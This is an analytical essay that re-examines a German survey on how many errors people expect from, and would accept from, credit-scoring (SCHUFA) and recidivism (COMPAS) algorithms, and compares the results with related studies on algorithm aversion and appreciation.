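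Rebitschek and colleagues suggest that educated people may be too optimistic because they see more marketing and more exaggerated media reports about AI. They also suggest that some people may be pessimistic because they know nothing about such systems, and others because they have fairly good reasons to distrust technology that could harm them.

Another possible explanation is that people with less schooling found the questions harder. They would then look more pessimistic even if they trusted the tools just as much, because a respondent who doesn't follow the questions and answers 50 each time gets an area of 0.50 and counts as a pessimist. Confusion can't push someone's area as far in the optimistic direction, because the highest possible area, 1, is only 0.19 above SCHUFA's 0.81. That could also help explain why the pessimists were further off than the optimists.

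### Did most people underestimate the errors?

According to the paper's abstract, "most respondents underestimated the actual errors made by algorithms", and its discussion repeats this for both credit scoring and recidivism. This is true for recidivism, where 61.0% of respondents thought COMPAS was more accurate than it is. For credit scoring, 45.5% overestimated the accuracy, which is the largest of the three groups but not a majority.

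The median respondent was approximately right about credit scores. Only 33.0% of answers were below 0.76 and only 45.5% were above 0.85, so the median lies between those values. The average German respondent slightly overestimated SCHUFA's errors by the paper's own method, expecting 20 errors per 100 when the published AUC, converted the same way, gives 19.

"Most" could be accurate under a looser count that treats everyone above 0.81 as an optimist, however small the difference. To form a majority, the optimists would need another 4.5 percentage points from the 21.5% in the middle band. There may well be enough of them, but the paper doesn't report how answers were distributed within that band. Such a majority would also include people who were off by one error in 100, which is hardly a misconception.

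(The paper also contains a misprint here. It gives a 95% confidence interval of 33.1% to 33.5% for the 33.0% who underestimated SCHUFA's accuracy, and this interval doesn't include the estimate itself. A simple random sample of 2,740 would give about 31% to 35%. The conclusion doesn't depend on it.)

### One point against a whole curve

A bigger problem is that the comparison measures people's answers and the tools' accuracy differently, and correcting this works in the paper's favour. A person who gives one miss rate and one false positive rate describes a tool at a single cut-off, so their answers give only the area under the two straight lines. The published AUCs of 0.81 and 0.68 also include the area between those lines and the full curve. Even someone who knew SCHUFA's exact error rates at its best cut-off would therefore get an area below 0.81 and might count as underestimating its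 accuracy.

The paper doesn't report how far below, but this can be calculated by assuming the same two bell curves of equal width that produced the upper benchmarks of 27 and 37 errors per 100.

Let d be the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The difference between the scores of a random defaulter and a random other person has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero, so:

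AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2), which means that d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

SCHUFA's AUC of 0.81 gives d = 1.24, and COMPAS's 0.68 gives d = 0.66.

Now set a cut-off at a distance c above the centre of the lower curve. The specificity is Φ(c) and the sensitivity is Φ(d − c). Raising the cut-off a little improves specificity and worsens sensitivity. The gain outweighs the loss until the cut-off reaches the place where the two curves cross, halfway between their centres. At that point c = d ÷ 2, and sensitivity and specificity are equal:

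best area for a single point = Φ(d ÷ 2)

This comes to 0.73 for SCHUFA and 0.63 for COMPAS, compared with respondents' averages of 0.80 and 0.75. The next table shows the same comparison as errors per 100, averaged over the two types of error.

| | Credit (SCHUFA) | Recidivism (COMPAS) |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents' average estimate | 20 | 25 |
| Benchmark as used in the paper | 19 | 32 |
| Benchmark at the best single cut-off | 27 | 37 |
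| Underestimate, paper's benchmark | none (1 too many) | 7 |
| Underestimate, single cut-off | 7 | 12 |

When their estimates are compared with errors measured the same way, people underestimated SCHUFA's errors on average, and they underestimated COMPAS's by much more than the paper reports. A credit score would need an AUC of about 0.88 to make only 20 errors of each type per 100. A recidivism tool would need about 0.83 to make only 25, but none of the larger studies in the 2022 review by Fazel and colleagues found an AUC above 0.75.

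Using the best cut-off also favours the score, because lenders have no reason to choose that cut-off. If a lender wanted to turn away only 5 of every 100 reliable customers, SCHUFA's bank score would miss about 66 of every 100 future defaulters, under the same assumptions. The average of the two error rates would be 35 per 100, well above the 20 that respondents expected.

#### How much depends on the bell curves?

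Real scores needn't follow bell curves, so we should check how much the result depends on that assumption. Stein proves in *General bounds on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* that a single pair of sensitivity and specificity values sets only upper and lower limits on the AUC. By the same reasoning, a known AUC sets only limits on how well the best possible cut-off can perform.

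Let e be the average of the false positive and false negative rates at the best cut-off. Sensitivity then exceeds the false positive rate by at most 1 − 2e at any cut-off. This limits the area under the curve (AUC) to at most 1 − 2e², so e is at most √((1 − AUC) ÷ 2). If the curve bulges outwards along its whole length, e is also at least 1 − AUC.

For SCHUFA, these limits are 19 and 31 errors per 100. The respondents' estimate of 20 is just above the lower limit. That estimate would be about right only if the curve had almost no bulge, as with a tool that sorts everyone into just two classes. SCHUFA's scores have many more levels, so the real figure is probably well above 20. For COMPAS, the limits are 32 and 40. The respondents' estimate of 25 is below both, so on average they underestimated its errors, whatever the exact shape of the curve.

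A count of actual errors, which doesn't require converting an AUC, supports this. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) cites Dressel and Farid's finding that COMPAS was right in 65.2% of cases, in data where 46% of people reoffended. That is about 35 errors per 100 cases, ten more than the Germans expected. Because almost as many people reoffended as didn't, this figure should be close to the average of the two error rates.

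#### Recounting the optimists

By a rough count from the paper's percentages, at least 67% of respondents gave answers on credit that imply an area of 0.76 or more, which is above the 0.73 that SCHUFA's score could reach at its best cut-off. About 75% gave answers on COMPAS that imply an area of at least 0.63, the most that COMPAS could reach. If the bell curves are roughly right, then for each tool, most respondents expected fewer errors than even the best cut-off would produce. The abstract's claim about credit is probably true, although the paper's figures don't establish it.

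The recount also changes who counts as too pessimistic. Someone who guessed 27 misses and 27 false positives for SCHUFA gets an area of 0.73, and the paper treats that person as having underestimated the score's accuracy. But 27 of each is the best estimate of the errors the score makes at its best cut-off. Some of the poorer and less educated respondents who seemed too pessimistic may therefore have been right, and some of the people who seemed about right were too optimistic. Counting them would require the individual answers, which the panel makes available to researchers under a data contract.

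### What did respondents think the questions meant?

Several features of the questions make it unclear what the answers measure, and the analysis so far has not accounted for them. Accounting for some of them would shrink the gap between how many errors people think the tools make and how many the tools actually make.

The credit question was about people who are "actually insolvent". SCHUFA's score forecasts whether someone will default, which is harder than recognising someone who is already insolvent. SCHUFA knows about many insolvent people from public registers, so a respondent who took the question literally could reasonably expect it to miss few of them. An AUC for future defaults isn't the right benchmark for that answer, and no published figure shows how many currently insolvent people SCHUFA takes for solvent.

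Rebitschek and colleagues discuss a similar ambiguity in the recidivism question. Being "at risk of recidivism" can mean that a person will reoffend, or only that they belong to a high-risk group. On the second reading, classifying someone as high-risk isn't an error even if they don't reoffend, because the program correctly identified the risk. Rebitschek and colleagues think that respondents who understood the question this way would have given higher estimates if asked about actual reoffending. If so, the true gap for COMPAS is smaller than the answers suggest.

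The benchmark of 27 errors per 100 for credit could also be too low, because SCHUFA itself reported the AUC of 0.81 behind it. If the real AUC were 0.75, the best cut-off would produce 32 errors per 100, and respondents would have underestimated them by 12 instead of 7. The 0.81 also describes SCHUFA's score for banks, while the interviewers asked about SCHUFA in general and mentioned phone contracts and flats. The scores for other industries may be more or less accurate.

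Respondents also had very little to base their estimates on. German courts don't use COMPAS, and many respondents had probably never heard of it before the interviewer described it. They knew SCHUFA by name, but SVRV's *WP08 Dokumentation Pilotstudie* (2024), a working paper from a German advisory council on consumer affairs, describes SCHUFA's exact algorithm as a trade secret. It adds that probably several million consumers have a poor credit score and can't always find out why. Even respondents who had probably dealt with credit scoring, because they were repaying a loan or had moved house, didn't give noticeably different estimates.

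The paper also mentions no reward for accurate answers, and the interview left little time for thought. Because answering was optional, about 11% of the sample is missing from the comparison for credit. If the people who skipped the questions knew they had no idea, the results overstate how firmly the public holds beliefs about these error rates.

### A general guess about computers?

People who don't know a particular tool may estimate its errors from a general idea of how often computers are wrong, and Rebitschek and colleagues say they can't rule this out. That would explain why the estimates were similar in all four scenarios, at about one error in four, and why respondents were further off for COMPAS than for SCHUFA. By the single cut-off measure, COMPAS makes about 10 more errors per 100 than SCHUFA, but respondents expected only 5 more.

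The order of the questions may have contributed. Everyone estimated SCHUFA's errors first, and a person who had just answered "20" for SCHUFA may have started from that number when asked about a program they didn't know.

If people do guess 20 to 25 errors per 100 for almost any program, the underestimate in the paper's title reflects the two tools' error rates as much as people's beliefs. The same guess would be too low for COMPAS and too high for a tool that made only 10 errors per 100. Rebitschek and colleagues see no reason to think that people underestimate errors only for these two tools, but they couldn't test this because they had no reliable accuracy figures for the job and health scenarios.

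Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by asking people to estimate the error rates of several tools, ranging from very low to very high. If people gave nearly the same estimate for every tool, they would be using a general guess. If their estimates rose with the true error rate but stayed below it, they would know something about each tool but trust all of them too much.

### Other surveys measure something vaguer

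No one seems to have repeated the survey with the same questions. SOEP lists only the 2021 paper and its preprint as using these data. Other public surveys cover the quality of algorithms, but they use words instead of the numbers the German team used.

The poll closest in subject is Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (2018). It surveyed 4,594 US adults and had a margin of error of 2.4 percentage points, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public attitudes toward algorithms shaped by privacy concerns, desire for ‘human element’*. Respondents read descriptions of four programs and said whether each would be effective. Of the respondents, 54% thought an automated personal finance score would be good at identifying good customers, and 49% thought a risk score would be effective in parole decisions. The shares were 47% for a program that screens résumés and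 39% for one that analyses videos of job interviews.

The Americans rated the finance score slightly above the parole score, as the Germans rated SCHUFA above COMPAS. But two people who both expect 25 errors per 100 can disagree about whether a tool is "effective", so the 49% can't show whether Americans overestimate or underestimate such tools. The poll's finance score also drew on many kinds of personal data besides financial behaviour, unlike an ordinary credit score.

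Many Americans evidently expected errors, judging by the reasons they gave for rejecting the scores. Among those who found the finance score unacceptable, one in five said that someone's online data doesn't accurately represent them, and 9% said that online habits have nothing to do with creditworthiness. Among those who rejected the parole score, 26% said that every person or situation is different and that it would be hard for a program to capture this. People also distinguished accuracy from fairness, at least for the finance score, which only 32% considered fair to consumers.

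Newer polls are about AI in general, and their results depend heavily on the wording. In a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,099 US adults, 47% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, and 45% trusted it not much or not at all. In *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey about the use of AI in writing clinical research documents, 66.9% of 1,010 respondents agreed that AI "always produces accurate and appropriate text and images".

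Hardly anyone who has used AI much could defend the word "always", and only a few Germans had thought any tool was perfect. The different samples and subjects may explain part of the contrast. People also tend to agree with survey statements, which is probably another reason. The patient survey had four answer options, two of which expressed agreement. Someone who thinks AI is usually accurate has no obvious option to choose and may well pick "agree". A question that asks for a number per 100 avoids this problem.

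### Experiments find errors in both directions

Experiments can show more than polls can, because the researchers know how accurate the AI is and can compare that with what participants believe. The results are mixed.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people generally overestimated the accuracy of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on multiple-choice questions. Participants saw the models' answers and explanations and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers, which researchers can read from the system, matched the share of correct answers much better than the participants' estimates did. People may have overestimated the models' accuracy because a chatbot's explanation can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong. SCHUFA and COMPAS produce scores without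 persuasive text, so this finding may not apply to them.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images or samples with the help of a biased AI and then estimated how often its recommendations had been wrong. The average estimate was 24.4% among people who had been told about possible errors and 20.5% among those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both numbers are close to what Germans guessed about tools they had never used. However, only participants who had noticed errors gave an estimate, and 18.4% of those who hadn't been told about possible errors noticed none. Counting them as 0% would lower their group's average to about 17%.

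*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a case in which people overestimated an AI's errors. The AI judged from images whether people were over 21, and participants saw its recommendations. In a survey afterwards, participants put its accuracy at 68.2% in one treatment group and 67.0% in the other. The AI was actually right 73.3% of the time when it recommended "over 21" and 80.0% of the time when it recommended "under 21".

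Individual beliefs were again much further off than the averages. The typical participant missed the AI's true accuracy by 13.8 percentage points in one group and 18.4 in the other. Both groups also thought the AI's "over 21" recommendations were about 7 to 9 points more reliable than its "under 21" recommendations, although the "under 21" recommendations were more reliable.

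## How many errors will people accept?

Respondents in the German survey expected about 20 to 30 errors per 100 from the algorithms. On average, they said they would accept at most 5 to 7.

The gap appeared in all four scenarios. Rebitschek and colleagues report it in percentage points, which here are the same as errors per 100:

| | Expected minus accepted false positives | Expected minus accepted misses |
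|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 14 | 14 |
| Recidivism | 18 | 21 |
| Job applicants | 17 | 17 |
| Healthy living | 17 | 16 |

(In the last two rows, a false positive is someone the program wrongly rates as suitable or healthy.) The gap is smallest for credit mainly because people expected the fewest errors there, while the limits hardly differed between scenarios. For recidivism, respondents were slightly less willing to accept misses than false positives.

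The half of the sample that answered about human experts set similar limits. People over 29 accepted about 1 or 2 more errors per 100 from a human than from an algorithm, and people under 29 accepted about 4 fewer. The difference was clearest in hiring, where respondents were a little stricter with algorithms.

People who expected more errors tended to accept more, but the correlations were modest, between 0.27 and 0.43. Accepted error rose more and more slowly as expected error increased, and levelled off at about 20 per 100. Perhaps people come to tolerate what they believe is normal. But the interviewers always asked for the estimate first, so someone who had just estimated 40 errors may have felt that accepting only 2 would sound unreasonable.

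### What would a tool have to achieve?

Rebitschek and colleagues applied the accepted rates to 1,000 borrowers, of whom 21 default within a year. On average, respondents required the tool to catch 20 of the 21 defaulters and allowed it to flag 58 of the 979 other people. It would then flag 78 people in total, and 20 of them would default:

PPV = 20 ÷ (20 + 58) = 26%

Even a tool that met this strict standard would be wrong about three of every four people it flagged. Respondents may not have realised this, because the questions didn't mention how rare default is.

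Rebitschek and colleagues report a much higher figure, with people requiring a PPV of 63%. Their figure differs because they calculated a PPV for each respondent and then averaged the results, which they note doesn't give the same answer as using the average error rates.

Suppose two people both accept one miss among the 21 defaulters. Anna accepts no false positives, so her PPV is 100%. Ben accepts 12 per 100 reliable borrowers, or 117 of the 979, so his PPV is 20 of 137, or 15%. Their PPVs average 57%. But they accept an average of 6 false positives per 100, and a tool with that rate would have a PPV of only 25%.

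The average PPV of 63% shows how much people disagreed. Accepting 3 or more false positives per 100 implies a PPV of at most 42%, so the average could reach 63% only if more than a third of respondents accepted 2 or fewer. Others must have accepted far more than the average of 6.

For recidivism, the average of the individual PPVs is 91%. Rebitschek and colleagues point out that people required a lower PPV for credit, although the credit tool is more accurate. People's error limits were about the same for both tools, so this doesn't mean they were stricter about recidivism. The base rate explains most of the difference in PPV. When 30.6% of people reoffend, a tool that makes 5 to 7 errors of each kind per 100 has a PPV of 85% to 89%.

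How good would a credit score have to be to satisfy the average respondent? The paper doesn't calculate this, but the model with two bell curves of equal width gives an estimate:

AUC = Φ((Φ⁻¹(sensitivity) + Φ⁻¹(specificity)) ÷ √2)

With a sensitivity of 20 in 21 and a specificity of 921 in 979, the AUC is about 0.99. The result for recidivism is nearly the same. The straight-line method gives a lower requirement of 0.95, which is still far above SCHUFA's 0.81 and COMPAS's 0.68.

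Under the same model, these tools could meet even half of the standard only by wrongly flagging most of the people who repay their loans or don't reoffend. To catch 20 of 21 defaulters, SCHUFA's bank score would have to flag about 650 of the 979 reliable borrowers instead of 58. To catch 94 of 100 reoffenders, COMPAS would have to flag about 81 of every 100 people who don't reoffend.

### Do people accept the errors that help them?

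Rebitschek and colleagues conclude that people judge errors partly by how much the errors could harm them personally. In the best example, respondents who had been unemployed in the past ten years were more willing to let a hiring program rate an unsuitable applicant as suitable, an error that could get them a job.

Other differences fit this idea less clearly. People with higher incomes accepted fewer errors of both kinds in both credit scoring and recidivism prediction. Older people accepted fewer misses in credit scoring and fewer false positives in recidivism prediction, where women accepted fewer misses. All these effects are small. The largest, for past unemployment, has a standardised coefficient of 0.15, and the coefficients for credit scoring are 0.06 or 0.07.

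The youngest respondents and households with up to 1,500 euros a month accepted the most errors, and graduates and the richest households accepted the fewest. This suggests that self-interest isn't the main reason, because a wrong refusal of credit probably hurts poorer people most and should make them strictest about false positives. Young and poor respondents also expected the most errors, so they may have been resigned to them.

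It is also odd that past unemployment made no difference when a human personnel manager judged the applicants, because an unsuitable applicant gains just as much from a manager's mistake as from a program's. Rebitschek and colleagues suggest that algorithms may amplify people's wish to avoid certain consequences. Chance is another possible explanation, because they examined many characteristics and types of error.

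Surprisingly, respondents accepted more false positives than misses in credit scoring. About 98% of people in Germany don't default, so the only error SCHUFA can make about them is a false positive. Rebitschek and colleagues call this finding puzzling and suggest that people fear harm to the economy more than harm to themselves.

The difference is smaller than the counts of 58 false positives and 1 miss suggest. The rates are about 6 and 5 per 100, and the second is imprecise because "20 of 21" is rounded to whole people. Respondents may also have been confident that SCHUFA would never misjudge them, or thought that someone it wrongly refused could find another lender. The survey didn't ask for their reasons.

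### Comparing a tool with perfection

In *People Reject (Superior) Algorithms Because They Compare Them to Counter-Normative Reference Points* (2016), Berkeley Dietvorst, who studies decision-making at the University of Chicago, suggested one possible reason people set a limit that no tool they know of can meet. He proposed that people stay with their usual way of forecasting by default. When offered an algorithm, they ask whether it meets some performance goal, when they should ask whether it does better than their usual method.

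Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, describes an experiment that supports this. Participants who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their goal stuck with human forecasts, even when they believed the algorithm would do better. The human forecasts would fall short even more often, but participants apparently didn't reject them for that.

The German answers are consistent with respondents stating a goal for algorithms. Respondents expected human experts to make about 25 errors per 100, so if they had judged algorithms by that standard, they could have accepted about as many from an algorithm.

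But they wanted human experts to meet nearly the same goal, so a high goal alone can't explain why anyone would prefer the human. Dietvorst's explanation also depends on the human being the default. In German credit scoring, SCHUFA is the default, and people may keep tolerating it even though it makes more errors than they call acceptable. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* also suggests that the default matters, because participants judged algorithms' mistakes less harshly when they learned that algorithms conventionally made the decisions.

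Einhorn proposed in 1986 that people expect every algorithm to err but believe that humans can be perfect, according to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020). The German survey gives little support to the claim about humans, since only a few respondents believed that experts were perfect. People could still think that a human is more likely than an algorithm to get a particular case exactly right.

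### Gambling on a perfect forecast

Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti developed that possibility in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020), which covers nine studies with 4,820 participants. They argue that each further unit of error bothers people less than the one before, a pattern called diminishing sensitivity to error. A forecast off by 2 seems much worse than a perfect one, but a forecast off by 12 seems hardly worse than one off by 10.

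People can prefer a forecaster with a larger average error if each additional unit of error bothers them less than the last. Suppose a person's dissatisfaction equals the square root of the error. An algorithm that is always off by 4 causes a dissatisfaction of 2. A human who is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half has an average error of 5 but causes an average dissatisfaction of only about 1.6, so this person would choose the human.

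According to Chicago Booth, participants in some experiments paid more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of a perfect forecast than to other models with the same average performance. In other experiments, Dietvorst and Bharti varied how unpredictable the task was and let participants choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. As the task became less predictable, more participants chose their own forecasts. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own were more likely to be perfect.

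If this applies to recidivism, people may reject tools where nobody can predict well. A more recent paper, *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025), supports the basic idea with 16 studies in which participants generally cared more about being right than about how wrong they would be on average. In one study, most participants refused to use a model designed to avoid large errors, so they earned less money.

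However, these experiments were about numerical forecasts, which can be wrong by a little or a lot. A prediction that someone will or won't default is either right or wrong. The method with the fewest errors is therefore the most likely to be right, so diminishing sensitivity gives no reason to prefer a worse one. Diminishing sensitivity could matter again when a tool reports a probability, because a judge who feels certain has a chance of being exactly right, while a 65% risk estimate never is, since the person either reoffends or doesn't.

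Dietvorst also warns that his findings concern single predictions and that people may think differently when they set a policy or consider many predictions at once. Answering the German question about errors per 100 is close to setting a policy.

The German data don't support the theory. In three scenarios, Rebitschek and colleagues found no link between people's willingness to take risks and the number of errors they accepted from an algorithm. They also saw no sign of diminishing sensitivity as accepted error rose with expected error. Neither result refutes Dietvorst and Bharti, though. A general question about risk may not capture how people feel about forecasting errors, and comparing different respondents can't show how one person reacts to each additional error.

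### Would people really reject a tool that exceeds their limit?

Rebitschek and colleagues conclude that people's acceptance of algorithms "appears to be conditional to strict accuracy requirements". But respondents gave up nothing by giving a strict answer. The interviewers didn't say what would happen if the tool failed to meet the limit, or who would make the decision instead. They also asked about each kind of error separately, so respondents could demand fewer misses without accepting more false positives in return.

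If respondents held to these limits, they would have to reject the human experts too, because they expected the experts to make far more than 5 to 7 errors per 100. That would leave nobody to decide which offenders to release. The answers are therefore better evidence of how few errors people want than of how many they would accept.

Researchers can learn more by forcing people to choose. In a conjoint experiment, participants compare or rank options that differ in several features, and the researchers infer from the choices how much each feature matters. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), participants compare hiring processes that wrongly reject 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. Even the 10% rate exceeds the German limit, so participants can't simply ask for fewer errors and have to weigh them against other features, such as a human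 review after a rejection.

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, applied this method to bank loans and release before trial. About 9,000 respondents chose between pairs of decision-makers, some human and some algorithmic. For each decision-maker, they saw the rate of loan default or of crime by defendants, and the false positive rates for white people and for minorities. The default or crime rate mattered most to respondents, and the difference between the two false positive rates mattered least.

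This makes the odd German result on credit more believable. People seem to care a great deal about the harm that misses cause, even when preventing it means giving up something else. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) also found that people weigh performance heavily. Support for algorithms designed to affect different groups equally fell sharply as they became less accurate than the alternative.

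#### Patients with eye disease

Medical studies have compared error rates with other features more directly. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, asked readers of a British charity's newsletter to rank 13 ways of assessing scans of the retina. The options differed in four features, and the researchers calculated how much each one contributed to people's rankings:

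| Feature | Options | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5%, 10% or 20% | 34.4% |
| Second reader | none, human or AI | 33.6% |
| Time to result | one, two or four days | 21.1% |
| First reader | human or AI | 10.9% |

The error rate mattered about three times as much as whether a human or an AI read the scan first. The average ratings of the two readers were almost identical, so the 10.9% doesn't reflect a general preference for humans. Some participants probably preferred a human and others an AI, and these preferences cancelled out in the average.

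Participants were also willing to accept more errors in exchange for having a checker. Clinton and colleagues gave each option a utility score, which measures how desirable it is. An error rate of 5% scored 0.86 and one of 20% scored −0.93. Having no checker scored −1.65, while an AI checker scored 0.74 and a human checker 0.90. Based on the sums of these scores, the average participant would prefer a 20% error rate with either kind of checker to a 5% error rate without one.

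They might still reject 20 wrong treatment decisions in 100, because they may have assumed that the second reader would catch most of the first one's mistakes. But they clearly let other considerations outweigh the 5% limit.

The percentages also depend on the options people were given. Error rates would probably have mattered much less if they had ranged only from 5% to 6%. Only 181 of the 374 people who responded finished the ranking, which many found difficult. The participants were volunteers, and their education and knowledge of AI may not be typical of patients. Those with more education were more tolerant of a 20% error rate, whereas German graduates were among the strictest about credit scores.

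#### Hospital staff in Copenhagen

A small Danish poll suggests that people accept fewer errors from AI than from humans. A hospital in Copenhagen had begun using an AI program to diagnose osteoarthritis of the knee from X-rays, and the program misclassified the first patient. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues then asked staff at a morning meeting of the radiology department how often humans and AI may make mistakes on this task (*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, 2023). The average answers from 44 people were 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI.

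The limit for humans was realistic, since earlier research had found that human readers disagreed with experts in 10% to 14% of such cases. The program had an error rate of 13% in an earlier test, about the same as the humans' but nearly twice what the staff would accept from it.

However, this result is sensitive to one outlier. Lenskjold and colleagues excluded a 45th person, who accepted 30% errors from humans and 80% from AI. Including this person would change the averages to 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI. The difference would then no longer be statistically significant, according to a rough calculation from the published figures (p would be about 0.07 instead of 0.002).

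The poll also asked everyone about humans first and AI second. Many of the staff were in effect setting a limit for themselves or their colleagues, and some may have heard about the program's failure with its first patient. The German survey, which used random assignment and a far larger sample, found no consistent difference.

#### Women at a screening clinic in Stockholm

How many errors people say they will accept can depend on whether they are asked about a person or a machine. For *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 women at the breast screening clinic of a hospital where an AI program was already checking mammograms alongside radiologists. The women were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from the AI. They felt that humans naturally make mistakes, while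 most expected technology used in healthcare to make none. Two also worried that an AI would make the same mistake systematically, whereas one radiologist might miss only a few cases in a day.

The interviewer then explained that a more sensitive setting would find more cancers but also lead to more healthy women being called back. The women agreed on the more sensitive setting, preferring the worry and extra appointments to the risk of an undetected cancer. A few had already said that neither humans nor AI could be right every time.

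Viberg Johansson and colleagues invited 63 women, and those who agreed to take part mostly trusted the healthcare system, so other patients may tolerate fewer errors. We also can't infer from these women's choice how many false positives people would accept from a recidivism tool, because a false positive in breast screening usually means another appointment, while a defendant whom a court wrongly treats as dangerous may spend months in jail.

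## Is the same mistake judged more harshly when a machine makes it?

The women at the Stockholm clinic would forgive a radiologist more readily than an AI for missing a cancer. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, a term that covers both judging an algorithm's mistake more harshly than a person's identical mistake and preferring a human forecaster to an algorithm that is at least as accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), tested the preference for humans in five experiments in which people bet money on a statistical model or a human forecaster.

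### Betting against the better forecaster

In the first experiment, 361 people played the part of admissions officers at a business school. They saw facts about real former students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model also predicted each student's rank from the same data.

Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made practice forecasts for 15 students and learned the true result after each. Another saw the model's forecasts for 15 students with the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

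The model was more accurate in all five experiments. For the students, the humans' average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's. In the two experiments where people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, it was almost twice as large. Of the participants who saw both forecasters practise, 83% saw the model do better.

Even so, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Seeing the human's mistakes didn't significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

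The size of the effect can be estimated from the published significance tests, which compare people who had seen both forecasters with people who had never seen the model perform:

gap = √(χ² ÷ N) × √(p(1 − p)) ÷ √(q(1 − q))

Here χ² is the test statistic, N is the number of people compared, p is the share who bet on the model, and q is the share who had seen both forecasters. The table assumes p was between 30% and 70%. It leaves out one experiment in which everyone saw both forecasters.

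| Task | Alternative to the model | Fall in bets on the model, in percentage points | Fall among those who saw the model do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Own forecasts | 37–41 | 30–33 |
| Airline passengers | Own forecasts | 12–13 | 9–10 |
| Airline passengers, larger repeat | Own forecasts | 14–16 | 11–12 |
| Students | Another participant's forecasts | 22–24 | 16–17 |

The fall of 9 to 10 points isn't statistically significant, but the others are. The effect was smallest in the airline task, where the model had its biggest advantage, so people may have given it some credit for that. But the tasks differed in other ways, such as the amount of practice, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

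Pride can't fully explain the results, because people also turned away from the model when the alternative was a stranger. But more people bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, which suggests that pride played some part.

### Had people hoped for perfection?

A simple explanation is that people expect a model to be nearly perfect and feel let down when it errs. In the larger airline experiment, participants with no practice did expect far too much. They thought the model would get 30 of 50 states exactly right and that they themselves would get 17, but the true figures were 6 and 2.

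However, people who had seen both forecasters learned that both were worse than they had thought. They lowered both estimates by about half, to 16 states for the model and 9 for themselves.

Three other findings suggest that disappointment isn't the whole explanation. In the smaller airline experiment, people who had seen the model perform said it did about as well as they had expected, though they may have misremembered, since they were asked after making their bets. Participants in every group thought the model was more likely than a human to make a perfect forecast. Even among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't.

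This last result also limits Dietvorst and Bharti's theory, described earlier, that people choose human forecasts as a gamble on being exactly right. Such a gamble can't be why someone prefers their own forecasts when they believe the model is more likely to be exactly right.

The first experiment shows more clearly where people's choices didn't match their beliefs. The next table gives the share of forecasts that participants expected to be within 5 percentiles of the truth. The actual shares come from the average bonuses, because each such forecast earned $1, up to a total of $10.

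| What participants had seen | Expected from the model | Expected from themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% |
| Only their own forecasts | 48% | 27% |
| Only the model's forecasts | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual share | 18% | 14% |

People who had seen only the model's performance expected to do slightly better than the model. They were wrong, but betting on themselves made sense given that belief. They had learned that the model was worse than it sounded, but hadn't learned the same about themselves.

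Most people who had seen both forecasters bet on themselves, even though on average they thought the model was better. This is better evidence of a double standard, but participants stated these beliefs after choosing and may have adjusted them to fit their choices.

Even after 15 rounds of feedback, people who had seen the model's forecasts expected 28% to 37% of them to be close to the truth, when only 18% were. People can therefore underestimate an algorithm's errors and still refuse to use it because of those errors.

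One possible reason for the double standard is that people expect humans to improve. Participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and getting better with practice. If they are right, past errors are less useful for judging a person's next forecast than a model's. But participants received no feedback during the ten paid forecasts, so they had no opportunity to learn from them.

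### Before anyone has seen a mistake

People who know nothing about an algorithm's record often prefer it to a human. Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), gave people advice and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants made an estimate, saw the advice and then made a final estimate. The researchers measured how far they moved:

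weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

For example, if someone guesses that a man in a photo weighs 143 pounds, receives the advice "163" and changes the guess to 153, they have given the advice a weight of 50%.

In the experiment with the photo, people gave the same numerical advice a weight of 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. The weights were 37% and 21% for predicting the popularity of songs, and 38% and 26% for predicting whether one person would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to give more weight to human advice.

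The participants in these studies hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake, which may explain why the results seem to contradict those of Dietvorst and colleagues. Logg and colleagues also repeated the airline task without showing anyone forecasts beforehand. When participants chose between the model and another person's forecast, 88% bet on the model, and 66% bet on it over their own forecast. People in the original experiments had also either preferred the model or been indifferent before they saw it perform.

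People can show "appreciation" for algorithms and still trust them less than they should. In a further experiment, some participants learned that the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. Following it completely would have been the most accurate strategy, but they gave it a weight of only 34%.

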